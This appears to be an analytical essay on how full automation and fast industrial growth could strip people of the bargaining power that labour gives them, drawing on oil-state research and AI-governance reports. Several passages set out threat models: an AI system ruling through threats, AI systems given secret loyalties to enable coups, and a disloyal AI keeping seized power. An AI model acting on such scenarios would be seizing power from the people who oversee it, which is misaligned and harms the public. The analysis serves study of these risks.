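Faster manufacturing would shorten this insecure period. Forethought notes that a faster industrial explosion could bring an AI takeover sooner, because many routes to takeover involve AI systems gaining control of new physical infrastructure. For example, the robot industry might have to double five times before it could replace those workers. An AI system that ruled through threats would then need them for another five years if the industry doubled every year, but for only ten weeks if it doubled every two weeks.

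## What people lose when production no longer needs them

An AI system that ruled through threats would be vulnerable to strikes and sabotage for as long as it needed workers, just as human rulers and employers are today. Once machines could do all the work, people would lose the protection this gives them, even if every AI system obeyed its owner and nobody attacked anyone.

### Why rulers have had to bargain

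People can deliberately influence governments and companies by voting, striking or boycotting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may have more influence because neither the economy nor the state can function without them. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies that treated everyone badly enough would run out of workers and customers.

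Kulveit and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

Workers' leverage sometimes came from their ability to stop production. Energy Humanities' *Carbon Democracy* recounts political theorist Timothy Mitchell's argument that coal helped make Western countries democratic. Coal was bulky and took millions of people to dig and move, so miners could halt an industrial economy by stopping the flow at a few points. When a mine needs only a dozen engineers to supervise its machines, the rest of the population has no such power.

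But people's usefulness can't fully explain why states came to treat them better. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two other reasons: the spread of liberal ideas, and greater wealth, which made it affordable to help the poor. Automation would add to that wealth. Rich democracies also spend enormous sums on pensioners, most of whom no longer work and are too old for military service. They do so partly because pensioners vote, and younger workers support the spending because they expect pensions of their own. But no society has yet had to decide how to treat its people when almost none of them were economically useful.

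### Three accounts of how people lose influence

Binder writes that rulers who live off oil can already ignore their people, and that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". He recalls that Leontief expected machines to replace human workers as engines had replaced horses in the fields and in the cavalry.

Drago and Laine develop the same comparison. In political science, a rentier state is a country that lives mainly on income from something like oil. Such countries tend to grow slowly and leave most of their people poor, which is called the "resource curse". In the "intelligence curse", AI takes the place of oil, and governments and companies have less reason to invest in people. Governments build schools and courts partly because productive people pay more tax, and companies pay well because they compete for talent. If AI did the work, this spending would bring no return.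 Parents might still want human teachers, but a government would gain nothing by paying for them.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. An oil state still needs people in its ministries and army, and its rulers know that the oil will run out, so they have some reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine also expect the ranking of rich and poor to become fixed. Talented people are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to sell their services, so today a few clever newcomers can beat a wealthy company. If anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of the best AI system, newcomers would lose that advantage.

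The process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require selfish rulers. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that let faster AI systems decide, and governments feel the same pressure from rival governments. Even if each step is sensible and every AI system does exactly what its user asks, people still end up with little influence over the result. Kulveit and colleagues also include culture, which the other accounts mostly leave out. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and watched, they could change what people wanted from their governments. Losses in one area would make losses in another more likely, since companies that profited from automation could use the money to lobby against limits on it.

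These accounts differ most about who ends up with the power. Binder thinks it will be rulers with automated industry. Drago and Laine expect it to be companies and governments that humans control, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think it could be no human at all.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts like the last one for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because people who lost their jobs could still vote to limit automation.

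### What oil states show

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the claim about oil in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP, and allowed for other possible influences on democracy, such as Islam. He found that oil makes states less democratic. According to *the paradox of plenty and democracy* (2012), a Developing World Politics blog post that summarises his results, the effect also appeared outside the Middle East and where exports were fairly small, particularly in poor countries.

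Ross considered three explanations. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say. Oil money also pays for stronger security forces. And growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to produce democracy. The first two explanations would also apply to income from AI, but the third applies less to countries whose people are already educated. Ross found only tentative support for these mechanisms. He also cited John Waterbury, a specialist who saw little evidence that heavy taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, though they had led to revolts.

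*Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, disputes the main finding. It uses several methods for analysing changes over time and finds no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on an overall democracy score, civil liberties or political rights.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured oil. Ross used oil exports as a share of GDP. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil a year, but one has a GDP of $20 billion and the other $200 billion. By Ross's measure, the first relies on oil ten times as heavily, but only because it produces so little else. Whatever kept it poor may also have kept it undemocratic, so his measure could exaggerate the harm oil does. Oil income per person largely avoids this problem. However, the argument about automation concerns how much a government depends on its people, and Ross's measure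 comes closer to that.

Oil states also differ greatly in how much they share with their people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat throughout that time. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers decide how much to share based on the threats they see to their own survival. If so, automated police could make rulers less generous by making them feel safer.

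#### Norway

Norway ranked 16th for reliance on oil in Ross's figures, with fuel exports worth 13 per cent of GDP, but it is one of the world's most democratic countries. Its government has saved over $1.7 trillion of oil money in a public fund, more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised the finance ministry, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 when it discovered oil, with honest officials, good courts and an active press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

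This is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which would also have strong institutions before the new wealth arrived. But Norway's government gets only about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and it still relies on Norwegians to staff the police, the army and the oil platforms. No oil state has ever been able to do without people altogether, so the effects of full automation could be considerably worse than anything in the oil data.

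### How few people could hold a state

Anyone who wants to seize a government needs accomplices, and any of them might expose the plot. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that the plot stays secret is about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 accomplices, 37 per cent with 100, and 90 per cent with 10. Real accomplices influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but a plot that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret.

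Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a Forethought report. They worry about AI systems that obey a head of state or company regardless of the law. They also worry that a developer could give AI systems secret loyalties that would remain after the army adopted the systems, and that a small group might have exclusive access to the AI systems best at planning, persuasion or hacking.

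A small group that built its own automated army would start years behind the state, so taking over the state's army would be easier.

Automation would also make it easier to keep power after seizing it. In 1920, soldiers led by Wolfgang Kapp and Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin and declared a new government. It collapsed within days, largely because workers held a general strike and many civil servants refused to obey it. If machines had run the power stations and ministries, the strikers and civil servants would have had little work to withhold.

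However, automated forces could also be harder to misuse than human ones. Drago and Laine note that software can enforce limits more tightly than social norms do. Robots that refused any order to arrest legislators would protect a democracy better than soldiers who might be persuaded to obey one. But copies of one system would probably all refuse or all obey, so much would depend on who could change their instructions.

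### A few people in charge, or none

The danger discussed so far is that a few people control the machines and everyone else depends on them. The other danger is that people keep their shares and votes, but AI systems make the decisions. Company directors would approve plans they can't check. Legislators would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials who wanted to review such decisions might need more AI systems to do it.

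More obedient AI would prevent some disasters, but it would make the first outcome easier, because a ruler could rely on the AI completely. Obedience would not be enough to prevent the second, because people who no longer understood their economy wouldn't know what orders to give.

The first outcome could also turn out badly for the new rulers, because a disloyal AI system could keep the power for itself. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and can't easily use other people to control it.

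#### What fast growth adds

Neither outcome requires an industrial explosion. Machines that cost less than workers could weaken people's position over several decades, even if output grew slowly. But fast growth would widen differences in ownership much sooner. Suppose the public owns half of all machines through a fund, and a few private owners have the other half. The private owners reinvest everything and double their holdings every year. The public consumes half of what its machines produce, so its holdings double every 20 months, going by Binder's figures. After five years, the public consumes eight times as much as before, but its share of the machines has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent. If private holdings instead grew by 3 per cent a year and public holdings by 1.5 per cent, the public would still have 48 per cent after the same five years.

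Fast growth would also give people less time to supervise AI systems. Over a four-year electoral term, an economy growing by 3 per cent a year becomes about 13 per cent larger. One that doubles every year becomes 16 times as large, so about 94 per cent of its machines would be newer than the last election. By the time voters could judge the results, AI systems would already have made most of the decisions about what to build.

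### What might protect people

#### Property and votes

People who own shares, directly or through a pension, would gain from automation even if they lost their wages. But many people own very little, and owners need courts and police to protect what they have. Drago and Laine's prediction that today's rich will stay on top assumes that the law will keep protecting property, even from the government. A government with automated forces might not need rich shareholders any more than it would need workers, and could take their factories.

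A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. But Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue and matter less, because a government would lose little by ignoring voters. An election result also takes effect only if officials and security forces carry it out. If their work were automated, a president who lost might only need to keep control of the software to stay in office.

#### Public ownership and transfers

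A government could buy shares in automated industry and pay everyone an income from them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on them for taxes, as in an oil state. Norway's oil fund works because its democracy is strong, so this remedy would be least reliable in countries where democracy is weak. Giving citizens shares they could not sell would spread control more widely, though they would still need courts to defend their ownership.

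Drago and Laine also argue that a country that paid a basic income could fall behind rivals that invested the money instead. This objection is serious at first but weakens as output grows. Consumption is now about four-fifths of output. Keeping it at today's level would take 40 per cent of output after one doubling and 2.5 per cent after five. Binder thinks that within about a decade of full automation, everyone on Earth could live like a wealthy American. But a low cost doesn't give rulers a reason to pay, as Equatorial Guinea shows. Governments also rarely pay benefits to foreigners, so people in countries without automated industry might get nothing.

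#### Being rich without being powerful

If the transfers did continue, people might live far better than they do now while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Many would probably accept this, since most people have little influence over the economy today.

People might not stay rich. Machines can make more houses and food, but not more land, and solar panels would compete with farms for it. If people controlled only a small share of all spending, the owners of expanding industry could outbid them for land and energy. Basic necessities could then become too expensive even though manufactured goods were almost free. A government could prevent this by reserving enough land and energy for people, but only if people still had enough political influence to make it.

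All these protections depend at least partly on courts, elections or a government willing to honour its promises. People would have the best chance of strengthening them while employers and governments still needed their work. Wages may be a poor guide to how long that will last. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers could therefore have the most bargaining power only a few years before they lost it, when good pay would give them little reason to use it.
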